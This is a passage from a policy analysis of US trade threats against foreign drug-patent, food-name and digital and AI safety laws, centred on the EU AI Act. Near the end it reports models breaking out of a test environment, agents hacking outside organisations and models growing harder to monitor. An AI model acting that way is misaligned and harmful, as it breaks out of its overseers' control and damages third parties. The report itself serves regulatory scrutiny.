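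The legal protection may also have weakened. WTO members had long agreed not to bring "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS, in which a country argues that another's lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it expected from the agreement. USTR reports that this moratorium expired in March 2026. A government could now face a WTO complaint over a lawful licence. If it lost, it would have to negotiate some adjustment but could keep the licence.

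### US policy on licences since 2024

USTR (2024) said it respected countries' right to grant compulsory licences and would not criticise them for using these licences in ways consistent with TRIPS. Wilson Center's *US Trade Rep Retreats from Defending American Intellectual Property Rights Abroad* (2024), a commentary by the trade scholar Marc Busch, argues that the 2024 report also ignored licences that did break the rules. For example, the report dropped earlier complaints that India used the threat of licences to force down prices. But a threat to license may be lawful, and Brazil's threats in 2001 led to price cuts without a licence.

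Colombia tested the policy almost immediately by licensing dolutegravir, an HIV drug, in April 2024. Denson, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that USTR had left this licence out of its report. Public Citizen testified that health groups had first sought a voluntary licence and that the company had refused.

The Trump administration reversed the policy. USTR's *2025 Special 301 Report* (2025) says that governments should issue compulsory licences only in "extremely limited circumstances" and after making every effort to reach a deal with the owner. It also objects to using them to help local companies or gain leverage over prices, and names Colombia, India, Indonesia, Russia and Türkiye. *USCC 2025 Special 301 Review Comment* (Denson, 2025) welcomed the change. The 2026 report repeats the passage.

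Both reports still express respect for the Doha Declaration but leave out the 2024 statement about the right to grant licences. Their standard is stricter than TRIPS, which neither limits licences to rare cases nor requires prior negotiation in emergencies.

So far the new policy has consisted mostly of warnings. The American drug makers' group PhRMA asked USTR to give priority to Colombia in its *Special 301 Submission 2026* (2026), but USTR kept the country on the lower Watch List and gave its licensing one sentence. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Vietnam Could Face Section 301 Probe over IPR Concerns* (2026) that USTR had taken none of the enforcement actions it threatened in its 2025 report. Public Citizen argues that official criticism alone deters lawful health measures. Colombia's retreat in 2016 fits that argument, though the threat involved aid as well as criticism.

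### German drug prices

In June 2026 USTR applied the same pressure to Germany, a rich ally, by opening a Section 301 investigation into whether it underpays for new drugs (USTR, 2026). USTR cited Germany's mandatory rebates and the extra discounts it gets for keeping negotiated prices secret, and set a hearing for 22 September. USTR argues that American patients pay too much of the world's research costs because other rich countries hold prices down.

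Germany had not overridden any patents, and TRIPS does not regulate what a public health system pays for drugs, so Germany has no TRIPS exception to invoke. Section 301 does not require USTR to show a breach. USTR told Germany to follow Britain, which had agreed to pay about 25% more for new medicines in exchange for relief from drug tariffs.

Knowledge Ecology International, the non-profit that Love now helps to run, had already criticised this policy in January. It argued that higher foreign drug prices reduce access and are unpopular everywhere. It wanted Washington to press its partners to spend more public money on medical research instead. That would address the complaint about shared costs more directly, but it would not raise drug companies' revenue.

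### Feta, parmesan and conflicting trade agreements

The United States is itself trying to limit an intellectual property right over food names. A geographical indication is a name that links a product to a place, such as Roquefort or Champagne. TRIPS protects these names against misleading use and gives extra protection to those for wines and spirits, but it makes an exception where a name has become the ordinary word for a product.

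The EU and the United States disagree about which food names have become ordinary words. Under EU law, only certain Greek producers may call their cheese feta. American dairies regard feta and parmesan as kinds of cheese that anyone can make. Some of the EU's protected names also conflict with international food standards. USTR complains that the EU reserved "havarti" for Danish producers in 2019, although a 2007 international standard was written on the assumption that many countries would make it.

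The EU and the US each ask other countries to adopt their rules. EU trade agreements list European names that the partner must protect. Under the EU's agreement with Canada, Canadian producers who already sold feta in October 2013 could keep using the name, but newcomers have to call their cheese "feta-style" or similar. In the recent US agreements, by contrast, Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan have promised not to restrict American products merely for using certain cheese and meat names. They have also promised fair and open procedures for protecting new names.

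Argentina has made promises to both sides, because it belongs to Mercosur, the South American bloc whose agreement with the EU protects about 350 European names. A government in this position can sometimes satisfy both, for example by reserving "Parmigiano Reggiano" for Italian producers and leaving "parmesan" free. That doesn't work for a single word such as "feta". If one agreement reserves the word and the other frees it, customs officers have to break one of them whenever American feta arrives.

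Mexico has a similar problem. In March 2026 it published a list of cheese names from a 2018 side letter with the United States, to help American exporters who use those names. USTR still objects to the names that Mexico protects under other trade agreements.

USTR argues that the EU should not demand protection for its food names in return for market access, because each name should be judged separately on its merits. But the US agreements also exchange tariff terms for rules on food names. Litigation led the EU to revise its regulation in 2006, after a WTO panel ruled the year before that the EU's system for protecting names discriminated against foreign products, partly because it required other countries to adopt a similar system.

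The commercial harm is harder to judge. USTR blames the EU's rules for part of a large gap in the cheese trade. According to its 2026 report, the EU sold more than $1.2 billion of cheese to the United States in the previous year and bought only $19.4 million. But American sales had tripled from the $6.3 million given in the 2025 report without any relaxation of the EU's rules, so other factors must matter too.

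Countries caught between two competing powers can get better terms, since each power will offer something in return for a promise, but those promises may conflict. AI safety rules might leave less room for compromise than cheese names do, because a country can divide a list of names between two partners but cannot both require developers to report serious incidents and promise not to require it.

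### When governments resisted successfully

South Africa, Brazil and Thailand all kept the measures that the United States opposed. People were visibly dying of a disease that existing drugs could treat, so the harm from giving in was easy to explain at home and to American voters. In the 1980s, by contrast, the people who would later pay more for patented medicines mostly did not know about the dispute.

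South Africa and Brazil also had allies. Patients' groups, churches, unions and foreign doctors supported South Africa, and an Indian company offered a price that could be compared with those of the patented drugs. Other governments then took up the same complaint, which led to the Doha Declaration. An isolated country has more to fear, because the country applying pressure can punish it with little harm to itself, and other countries may learn from the example.

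A legal justification made resistance easier to defend. South Africa could say that it was following the treaty the United States had demanded, and Washington never took the dispute to the WTO. But Colombia could also cite the Doha Declaration in 2016, and it still gave way on Glivec. A legal justification seems to help most when the target country can also withstand the penalty.

Opinion in the United States mattered most in the South African case. Gore's office and health officials opposed the trade agencies within the government, and activists could embarrass Gore because he was running for president. The campaign might have achieved much less if the administration had not been facing an election, or if voters had not cared about AIDS in Africa.

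The pressure was also fairly mild. South Africa lost no existing trade preferences, Brazil faced a WTO complaint, and Thailand lost preferences on three products. None faced a tariff on most of its exports. These cases are therefore weak evidence that public campaigns could defeat the broader tariff threats that the United States has made since 2025.

A government defending a frontier AI safety law would have some of the same advantages. American opinion is divided, and California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, so it is awkward for US officials to call similar duties abroad unreasonable. But severe AI accidents have had few visible victims so far, and WTO members have not adopted a declaration on AI safety comparable to the Doha Declaration on public health.

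## US trade threats against digital and AI laws since 2025

Between February 2025 and July 2026, the Trump administration threatened tariffs, limits on chip exports and fees on foreign services in response to other countries' digital laws. It also barred five Europeans from entering the United States. The Office of the US Trade Representative listed the EU AI Act as a trade barrier in both 2025 and 2026. But nearly all the threats concerned taxes, antitrust fines or rules on online speech, and the AI Act's safety duties were a small part of the dispute.

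### How a company's complaint becomes a listed barrier

The National Trade Estimate, like the Special 301 lists, begins with a call for complaints. USTR (2025) invited comments for the 2026 edition in mid-September, and industry groups were filing them at the end of October. USTR staff then work with other agencies and US embassies and send the report to the president and Congress by 31 March (USTR, 2026). A listing carries no automatic penalty. Trump gave the 2025 edition more weight by holding it up when he announced his "reciprocal" tariffs that April, and St. Louis recalls he called it a "special book".

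AI was one item among many in the industry submissions. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, listed the AI Act alongside the EU's privacy law, its rules on foreign investment, its draft rules on cybersecurity and space, and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, included AI in a list of possible barriers ranging from customs rules to data flows. The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) devoted about 16 pages to the EU and about four to China.

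USTR's attitude to these complaints changed with the administration. The 2024 report, under President Biden, recognised a "sovereign right" to regulate, as Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* (2025) notes. The tech lobby group NetChoice (2025) had criticised that edition for failing to stand up for American companies, but called the 2025 edition a "much-needed shift" and singled out the complaints about the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. USTR listed the AI Act again in 2026.

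Public Citizen's *Map* (2026) counts 76 countries whose digital policies USTR criticised in 2026, up from 65 the year before. It matches each criticised policy with the industry groups that had complained about it. For Pakistan, it shows five policy areas and six lobby groups. This overlap is weaker evidence of corporate control than Public Citizen suggests, because USTR asks companies for complaints and would probably use many of them. The share of complaints that USTR rejected would be a better test of its independence.

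### The AI entries in the 2026 report

Public Citizen describes the AI rules under attack as including "safeguards imposing transparency and accountability measures". This description fits the EU AI Act but not most of the other AI policies on the list.

| Jurisdiction | Policy that USTR criticised | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Safety, together with rules on particular uses of AI and a copyright duty |
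| Japan | ¥72.5 billion for domestic companies to buy AI chips and build infrastructure | Subsidy |
| South Korea | Government tender for AI chips and cloud services, open only to Korean companies | Procurement |
| Ecuador | Rules favouring domestic suppliers | Procurement |

St. Louis counted two more jurisdictions without naming them, and one of those entries could still involve regulation. None of the four entries in the table is mainly about copyright, which USTR raised in its Special 301 report instead.

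USTR's new section on AI in its South Korea chapter concerns a May 2025 tender that excluded American bidders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). The South Korean entry is the easiest to mistake for an attack on a safety law, because the country's AI Basic Act had taken effect two months before USTR published it.

The 2026 report also has much more on where governments keep their data, with about 50% more references to cloud services and data storage than in 2025 and the first use of the term "sovereign cloud" (Geist 2026, *The Global Battle for Data Control*). One target is a Canadian plan to buy cloud services only from providers that no foreign law can force to hand over data without Canada's consent. Geist traces the plan to the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they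 store it. USTR does not mention that law. These complaints affect who runs a government's AI systems but have little bearing on what a developer must do before releasing a dangerous model.

### Threats from February 2025 to July 2026

Velliet (2026), in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French institute Ifri, describes most of the measures that the administration used against European digital rules up to early 2026. The main threats, with those that followed, were these:

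| Date | US action | Stated grievance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump tells USTR to consider new Section 301 cases | Digital services taxes | Tariffs |
| August 2025 | Trump threatens countries that "attack" American tech companies | Digital taxes and regulations | Tariffs and limits on chip exports |
| September 2025 | Trump threatens a Section 301 case against the EU | A $3.5 billion antitrust fine on Google | Tariffs |
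| November 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asks the EU to relax its digital rules | Digital rules and cases against Google, Microsoft and Amazon | No relief from steel and aluminium tariffs |
| 16 December 2025 | USTR threatens European service companies | EU taxes, fines, lawsuits and directives | Fees or restrictions on services |
| 23 December 2025 | The State Department bars five Europeans | Alleged censorship | Entry bans |
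| June 2026 | Trump threatens countries with digital services taxes | Digital services taxes | A 100% tariff |
| 24 July 2026 | Trump announces a Section 301 investigation of the EU | Fines on American tech companies | A "substantial" tariff |

The February 2025 memorandum revived a dispute over digital services taxes. The first Trump administration had opened Section 301 cases over these taxes in 2020, and the Biden administration closed them after negotiations in 2021. France, Britain, Italy and Spain were among the countries that still had such taxes.

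Canada gave up its digital services tax four months after the memorandum, while Trump was refusing to continue trade talks. This is the clearest concession in the sequence, because the Canadian government's own announcement linked the decision to the talks. In March 2026, nine months after Canada halted collection, USTR still counted Canada among eight jurisdictions with a digital services tax or an equivalent.

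Other governments also became more cautious about digital taxes. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, found that new developments on digital taxation fell by more than half in the eight months after the memorandum. It also found promises not to impose such taxes in seven trade deals. Britain reached a deal with Washington but kept its tax. Trade pressure is the most obvious cause of the fall, though governments may simply have been waiting to see what others would do.

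The threats also led European companies to argue for the US position. In October 2025 the French parliament considered raising its digital services tax, and Republicans in Congress threatened "aggressive retaliatory action". Champagne producers, who feared a tariff on their wine, wrote to the legislator responsible and attached the letter from Congress. Velliet cites a Radio France investigation, published in January 2026, into how the United States got France to drop the increase. Trade threats could turn companies against an AI law in the same way.

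The December threat was unusual because USTR proposed to penalise services, which normal tariffs cannot reach. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that USTR named DHL, SAP, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. A fee on Mistral's American sales would fall directly on the AI industry. USTR also warned other countries against an "EU-style strategy". Ronan Murphy, writing for the think tank CEPA, thought that governments planning similar rules might now reconsider.

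The entry bans put pressure on individual officials, although they were not trade measures. They applied to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four people from organisations that work against disinformation and online hate. Breton had been in charge of AI policy as well as platform rules, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused all five of promoting censorship. Republicans on a House committee had also published the names and email addresses of Commission staff who enforce digital rules. The risk of being barred from the United States gives an official a personal reason to be lenient, which a steel tariff would not.

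Free speech dominated the administration's public complaints about European digital rules. Velliet analysed X posts by American officials and members of Congress criticising these rules between January 2025 and February 2026, and found that more than 60% raised censorship or free speech. The critics' main target was the Digital Services Act, which regulates how platforms handle illegal content. But most American tech companies were more concerned about the Digital Markets Act, the privacy law and the AI Act, because these cost them more.

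### After the Supreme Court ruling

Until February 2026, Trump could impose tariffs over foreign laws almost as soon as he announced them, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. On 20 February, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs. Trump ended the emergency tariffs by executive order the same day and replaced them with a temporary surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to documents listed by JETRO (2026).

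As the 10% worldwide surcharge was about to lapse in July, the administration used Section 301 to announce double-digit tariffs on goods from more than 60 countries, saying those countries did too little to keep out products made with forced labour. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) describes these tariffs as a replacement for the surcharge.

Section 301 is slower than emergency powers because it requires consultations and public comments. To impose tariffs over the EU AI Act, USTR would have to state publicly which of the Act's obligations it considered unreasonable, and safety researchers could file comments in reply. The EU would also learn what it had to change. Under emergency powers, it could not be sure whether relaxing one law would lower the tariffs on its goods.

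The difference may be smaller in practice, because the forced labour tariffs show that the administration can use one complaint to put tariffs on most large US trading partners at once. The ruling removed the fastest way to impose tariffs, but an administration willing to wait can still use them to punish almost any regulation that costs American companies money, even one that breaks no trade agreement.

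The end of the emergency tariffs also weakened some of the deals governments had made to reduce them. St. Louis argues that countries should not feel bound by promises made under an illegal threat. A government that agrees with this argument still has to consider that Washington could open a Section 301 case against it.

The ruling may have given the administration another way to apply pressure, because importers wanted refunds. In December 2025, before the ruling, an interviewee in Washington told Velliet that officials could press companies to lobby the European Commission against its digital rules or risk a long delay in any refunds. This claim rests on one anonymous interview, and it is not clear whether officials did this.

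### The investigation announced in July 2026

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April 2026 that the US and EU were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". In June, ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) set out how a case against that law could work if the talks failed. On 21 July, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress had asked Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

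Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for steering search and app store users towards its own services. On 24 July Trump wrote that his post should serve as notice of an immediate investigation and predicted that the fines "will be entirely reversed". Greer said the Commission's action endangered both the talks and the 2025 EU-US trade deal. Corlin and Ruffino (2026) report in *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines* that the Commission welcomed further dialogue but insisted on its regulatory "autonomy".

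USTR has to open a Section 301 case, after taking advice from a committee of government agencies, so a post by the president does not open one. In its investigation of German drug prices, which began a few weeks earlier, USTR (2026) published a notice describing the practices at issue, requested talks with Germany and took written comments until 10 August. As of early December 2026, USTR does not appear to have published an equivalent notice for the EU's digital rules. If it has not, no legal deadline is running and the investigation has no official scope.

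Trump's post was about fines on Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and other companies. The two laws that the members of Congress named did not include the AI Act. A formal investigation could therefore leave out AI safety, though USTR could add it. American officials often treat EU digital laws as a single package, and Murphy lists the AI Act among those laws.

Several of these threats closely followed EU fines on American technology companies. Trump responded to the Google fines of September 2025 and July 2026 within a day, and USTR's December threat came less than two weeks after the EU fined X €120 million. The Commission could not fine a developer under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, nine days after Trump announced the investigation. Its first large fine on an American AI developer would probably bring a similar response. A quiet request for more testing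 would be less likely to provoke one, because it gives the president no large sum to object to.

The administration has threatened Section 301 action over EU digital rules more often than it has taken it. Trump made the threat in September 2025, an anonymous source told Bloomberg in December that a case was being prepared, and Trump announced one in July 2026. European officials may start to discount these threats, though Canada's experience in August 2026 suggests that doing so is risky.

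The EU faces tariffs unrelated to its digital rules. USTR (2026) found in November that 14 economies have more manufacturing capacity than they need and that this burdens American commerce. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* describes a separate inquiry into the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports.

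Repealing the AI Act would not resolve either complaint, so the EU has less to gain from conceding on AI. But the separation is only legal, and American negotiators could still offer to discuss the new tariffs in return for looser digital rules, as Lutnick had already done with steel tariffs.

### The case for pressure

The main argument for the threats is that the laws discriminate against American companies. According to *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in the EU* (2025), a report by the tech trade association CCIA, five of the six companies covered by the Digital Markets Act are American, as are 21 of the 22 services. The complaint has some support in both American parties. Lou Correa, a Democratic congressman from California, told a hearing in December 2025 that the EU was putting a "target on the backs" of American companies.

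These numbers show an unequal burden, but a neutral law could also produce one. Velliet replies that the thresholds measure size and that American companies dominate the market. To show discrimination, the critics would need to find large European platforms that the thresholds were drawn to exclude. USTR's list of European companies includes DHL, which delivers parcels, and Publicis, which sells advertising, so their freedom to operate in the United States is weak evidence of how the EU would treat a European platform the size of Google.

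The argument is weaker for the AI Act's safety rules than for platform laws. The Digital Markets Act sets thresholds for revenue and users, which directly measure commercial success. The AI Act uses training computation, which at least plausibly relates to what a model can do. The AI Act also covers a European developer, according to the count Nagrath cites. The Commission could still enforce the rules unfairly.

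Critics also object to the cost of compliance. ICLE estimates that each of the EU measures it names directly costs, or is likely to cost, major American tech companies more than $100 million a year. It expects the indirect costs, such as delayed products and abandoned research, to be much larger. If the estimate is per company, $100 million is about 0.04% of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal year 2025, but it would be a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. The estimate also covers the whole AI Act, including its rules for uses such as hiring, so the frontier safety duties alone must cost less. California, New York and Illinois require some of the same work, and a developer can reuse much of it to comply with the EU law.

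The third argument is that regulation will help China win. The White House's 2025 AI plan says American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep their lead, and Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry. Velliet notes that American tech companies have used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation at home since the late 2010s. That gives them a motive to exaggerate the threat, though it may still be real. Chinese developers that sell in the EU must also follow the AI Act, so the law would help them mainly by slowing American research. Supporters of the argument have offered little evidence that assessing and reporting risks delays new models enough to matter.

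Trump objected more broadly to "globalist regulation" of AI at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in November 2026. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told the other leaders the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation", but also said that the technology's "bad elements" needed careful management. He did not explain which rules would manage those risks without being the robust regulation he opposed.

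### The case against pressure

Opponents argue that a country's voters should decide what risks to accept from products sold there. St. Louis applies this argument to everything from privacy to food safety. American officials have answered that the EU is undemocratic, and Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau called it "unelected, undemocratic, and unrepresentative". But the directly elected European Parliament and the ministers of the member states both voted for the AI Act.

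The administration has also struggled to win support at home for limiting AI regulation. In 2025 it backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026, 50 Republican state legislators signed an open letter protesting White House pressure on their AI bills. Many opponents of the ban were defending the powers of American states, not those of foreign governments.

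American officials have a better point when they complain that European rules reach into the United States. Velliet replies that the EU regulates only services offered to people in Europe, which is true of the legal text, but developers usually train one model for the whole world. If the Commission ordered a company to fix a dangerous ability in that model, Americans would probably get the changed version too. They would benefit if the change made the model safer, but it would be an intrusion if it only made the model less useful.

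The public safety argument against trade pressure is that the companies asking for it would save money while other people bore the added risk. Public Citizen's *Method to the Madness* lists AI rules among the consumer protections that tech companies want removed. It gives strong evidence of who is lobbying but weaker evidence of how much harm the rules prevent. Few of its examples concern catastrophic accidents, and similar reasoning would also count against pressure on a digital tax. Velliet names Anthropic as an exception to tech companies' general support for deregulation.

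The safety argument is strongest for the frontier rules, because harm from a frontier model could cross borders. If a European regulator found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Americans would also want to know. If a US threat persuaded the EU to stop checking for such dangers, Americans would lose a safeguard that costs US taxpayers nothing.

Pressure can also backfire. Murphy reports that officials in Brussels and European capitals privately think the public attacks make it harder to simplify EU rules, because any cut now looks like surrender. These officials have an interest in saying so, since it is a polite way of asking Washington to stop. The left-leaning American Prospect argues that the pressure has led Brussels to step back on tech regulation. If so, threats can work even where they cause resentment.

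## Whether trade threats have changed AI safety laws

Since February 2025 the EU has postponed part of its AI Act, and South Korea has deferred most fines under its AI law. Britain's government has not delivered the frontier AI law it promised, and Brazil's congress has left a broad AI bill unfinished. All four were under some American trade pressure at the time but also had their own reasons to slow down. None has publicly traded a frontier safety rule for tariff relief.

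### A test for influence

A good case that trade pressure changed a law needs four kinds of evidence:

- The sender made a specific demand about that law.
- The later change matches the demand in its content, and not just in its general direction.
- People who took part in the decision, or their documents, confirm that the pressure mattered.
- No other explanation accounts for the change equally well.

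Canada's digital services tax meets all four conditions. Canada dropped the same tax that Washington had objected to, did so just before collecting it, and tied the decision to the trade talks.

The fourth condition is the easiest to neglect. A delay that was likely anyway is weak evidence that pressure caused it, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that American pressure did or did not affect the EU's decision. If the EU had an 80% chance of postponing some AI rules without pressure and a 90% chance with it, the postponement should raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to 53%. If Canada's chance of abandoning the tax just before the first payment was 2% without pressure and 60% with it, the same calculation raises the estimate from 50% to 97%.

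A case can fail the test even though the pressure worked, because governments make demands in private and ministers rarely admit to giving in. Pressure can also be one of several causes, for instance when it helps officials who already wanted a weaker law. The grades below therefore rate the strength of the evidence. "Suggestive" means that people close to the decision say American policy mattered but the test's other conditions are not met, and "weak" means that the case rests mostly on timing.

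| Case | Specific US demand | Matching change | Evidence from decision-makers | Rival explanation | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: digital services tax | Yes | Yes | Official announcement | None as good | Strong |
| EU: delay to high-risk rules | Only general demands to loosen digital rules | Partly | One unnamed official mentioned talks | Strong | Weak |
| EU: duties on frontier models | Yes | No | None | Not needed | None |
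| South Korea: deferred fines | None known | No demand to match | None | Strong | Weak |
| Britain: delayed frontier bill | None known | No demand to match | Unnamed party sources | Fairly strong | Suggestive |
| Brazil: stalled AI bill | None known | No demand to match | None | Strong | Weak |
| Brazil: digital markets bill | Yes, from Congress and US business | No, the lower house passed it | None | Not needed | None so far |

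### What the EU's Digital Omnibus changed

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI is the first set of formal amendments to the AI Act, and its stated aims are to reduce the regulatory burden and fix problems in applying the law. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as the law firm Garrigues reports. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

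| Subject | Before | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | Once standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Once standards were ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
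| Banned practices | Eight | Eight | Ten |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Kept | Kept |

The delays are long, at 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. But *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide that records 11 changes to the Act, points out that the amendments left in place everything already in force, including the duties on frontier models, which had applied for almost a year.

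In some respects the final text is stricter than the Commission's proposal. Legislators shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated content and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers. Washington had asked for looser digital rules, so it seems unlikely to have asked for these changes.

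### American pressure and its rivals in Europe

The United States did make one specific demand about the frontier rules. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice, a voluntary guide for developers on meeting the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission published the code in July 2025 anyway, with a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Successive drafts had become less demanding, but developers had lobbied for that too, so nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the letter contributed.

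Later demands were much broader. According to Nguyen and Luck of CSIS, the EU and the United States agreed in August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase that could cover almost any rule, although the Commission said its two main platform laws were not up for negotiation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made his offer on steel tariffs on 24 November, five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so the offer cannot have caused the proposal. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, rejected the offer three weeks later and promised to protect Europe's "tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025).

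The best evidence for American influence on the Omnibus comes from an anonymous senior EU official. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times quoted the official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about adjustments to the AI Act and other digital rules. This shows that the two sides discussed the subject, but not that the Commission changed anything as a result.

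The rival explanations are stronger, and the most practical is that the technical standards for high-risk systems did not exist yet. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what "accuracy" or "human oversight" means for a product such as software that ranks job applicants. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. Member states were late too. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their contact points for enforcement, which were due the previous August, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

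Some Europeans had also asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness has shaped much of the Commission's agenda, asked that September for the high-risk stage to be paused. The Omnibus is much closer to Draghi's request than to anything Washington asked for.

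The Omnibus delayed the EU's high-risk rules, which European industry disliked, but left the rules on general-purpose models unchanged. American developers bear most of the burden of the model rules, while the high-risk rules also affect European banks, hospitals and manufacturers. If American pressure had been the main cause of the Omnibus, the EU would probably have weakened the model rules. American threats may still have helped supporters of the delay, who could argue that Europe should avoid another dispute with Washington, but the delay can be explained without them.

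Timing alone is weak evidence that trade pressure changed a law. The Commission published its decision to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI on 11 February 2025, the same day that Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation in Paris. But the decision was part of the Commission's yearly work programme, which it prepares well in advance, and the Commission said that it saw no prospect of agreement on the directive. The directive was also about compensation for victims, and would not have required anyone to test a frontier model.

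### Enforcement since August 2026

Trade pressure could also affect enforcement without changing the text of the Act. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers that include restricting a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes a change of tone. The firm had found the office very cooperative until then, but now the office expected companies to have their documents ready, and it put extra questions to the providers of models with systemic risk. The office also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

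By then the office had a serious incident to deal with. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, running in a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

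In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories want the Commission to go further if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want it to be able to check what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

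As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer or ordered a model off the market. This might be restraint under American pressure, since a large fine is what has usually provoked Trump. But four months is a short time for a case of this kind, and there is a real legal question about testing. American threats also did not stop the Commission from fining Google under another law in July. The evidence of restraint would be stronger if the Commission found a clear breach by an American developer and took no action, or treated a European developer more harshly for the same conduct.

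### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, almost four weeks before Trump returned to office, so the trade threats of 2025 could not have shaped its contents. They might have influenced the implementing decree, which the government wrote during 2025, and the decision to defer most fines for at least a year.

South Korea's decree set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added other criteria, which apparently left no model covered when the law took effect. The government might have chosen this threshold to avoid annoying Washington, or because it hoped to build up its own AI developers. It could also have taken the figure from American rules without being asked to.

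South Korea kept a rule that would have been a more natural target for American pressure. Large foreign providers without an office in the country must appoint a local representative to deal with the regulator. The rule applies only to foreign companies, and most of those large enough to qualify are American. A company qualifies if it has yearly revenue above 1 trillion won (about $680 million), revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or more than a million daily users in South Korea.

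The deferral of fines covers both Korean and foreign companies. Korean start-ups had complained that they were unprepared for the law, and a fine of about $20,300 would matter much more to them than to Google or OpenAI. American developers gain very little from the delay, so they are unlikely to have been the reason for it.

American pressure on South Korea's other digital rules is much better documented than pressure on its AI law. In a joint statement on trade in November 2025, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. The statement named rules for online platforms and network usage fees, which internet providers want to charge companies such as Netflix, but not the AI Basic Act. USTR's 2026 complaint about South Korean AI policy concerned a government tender. A negotiator could later extend the promise to an AI law, but so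 far the specific demands have been about other things.

### Britain

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise in the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans. Ministers were at first preparing a short bill that would have required developers to hand over their models for testing by the government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute was already testing models, but only with the companies' consent.

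In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers had delayed Britain's AI bill to align with the Trump administration and were worried that regulation would make the country less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a comprehensive bill that also covered copyright.

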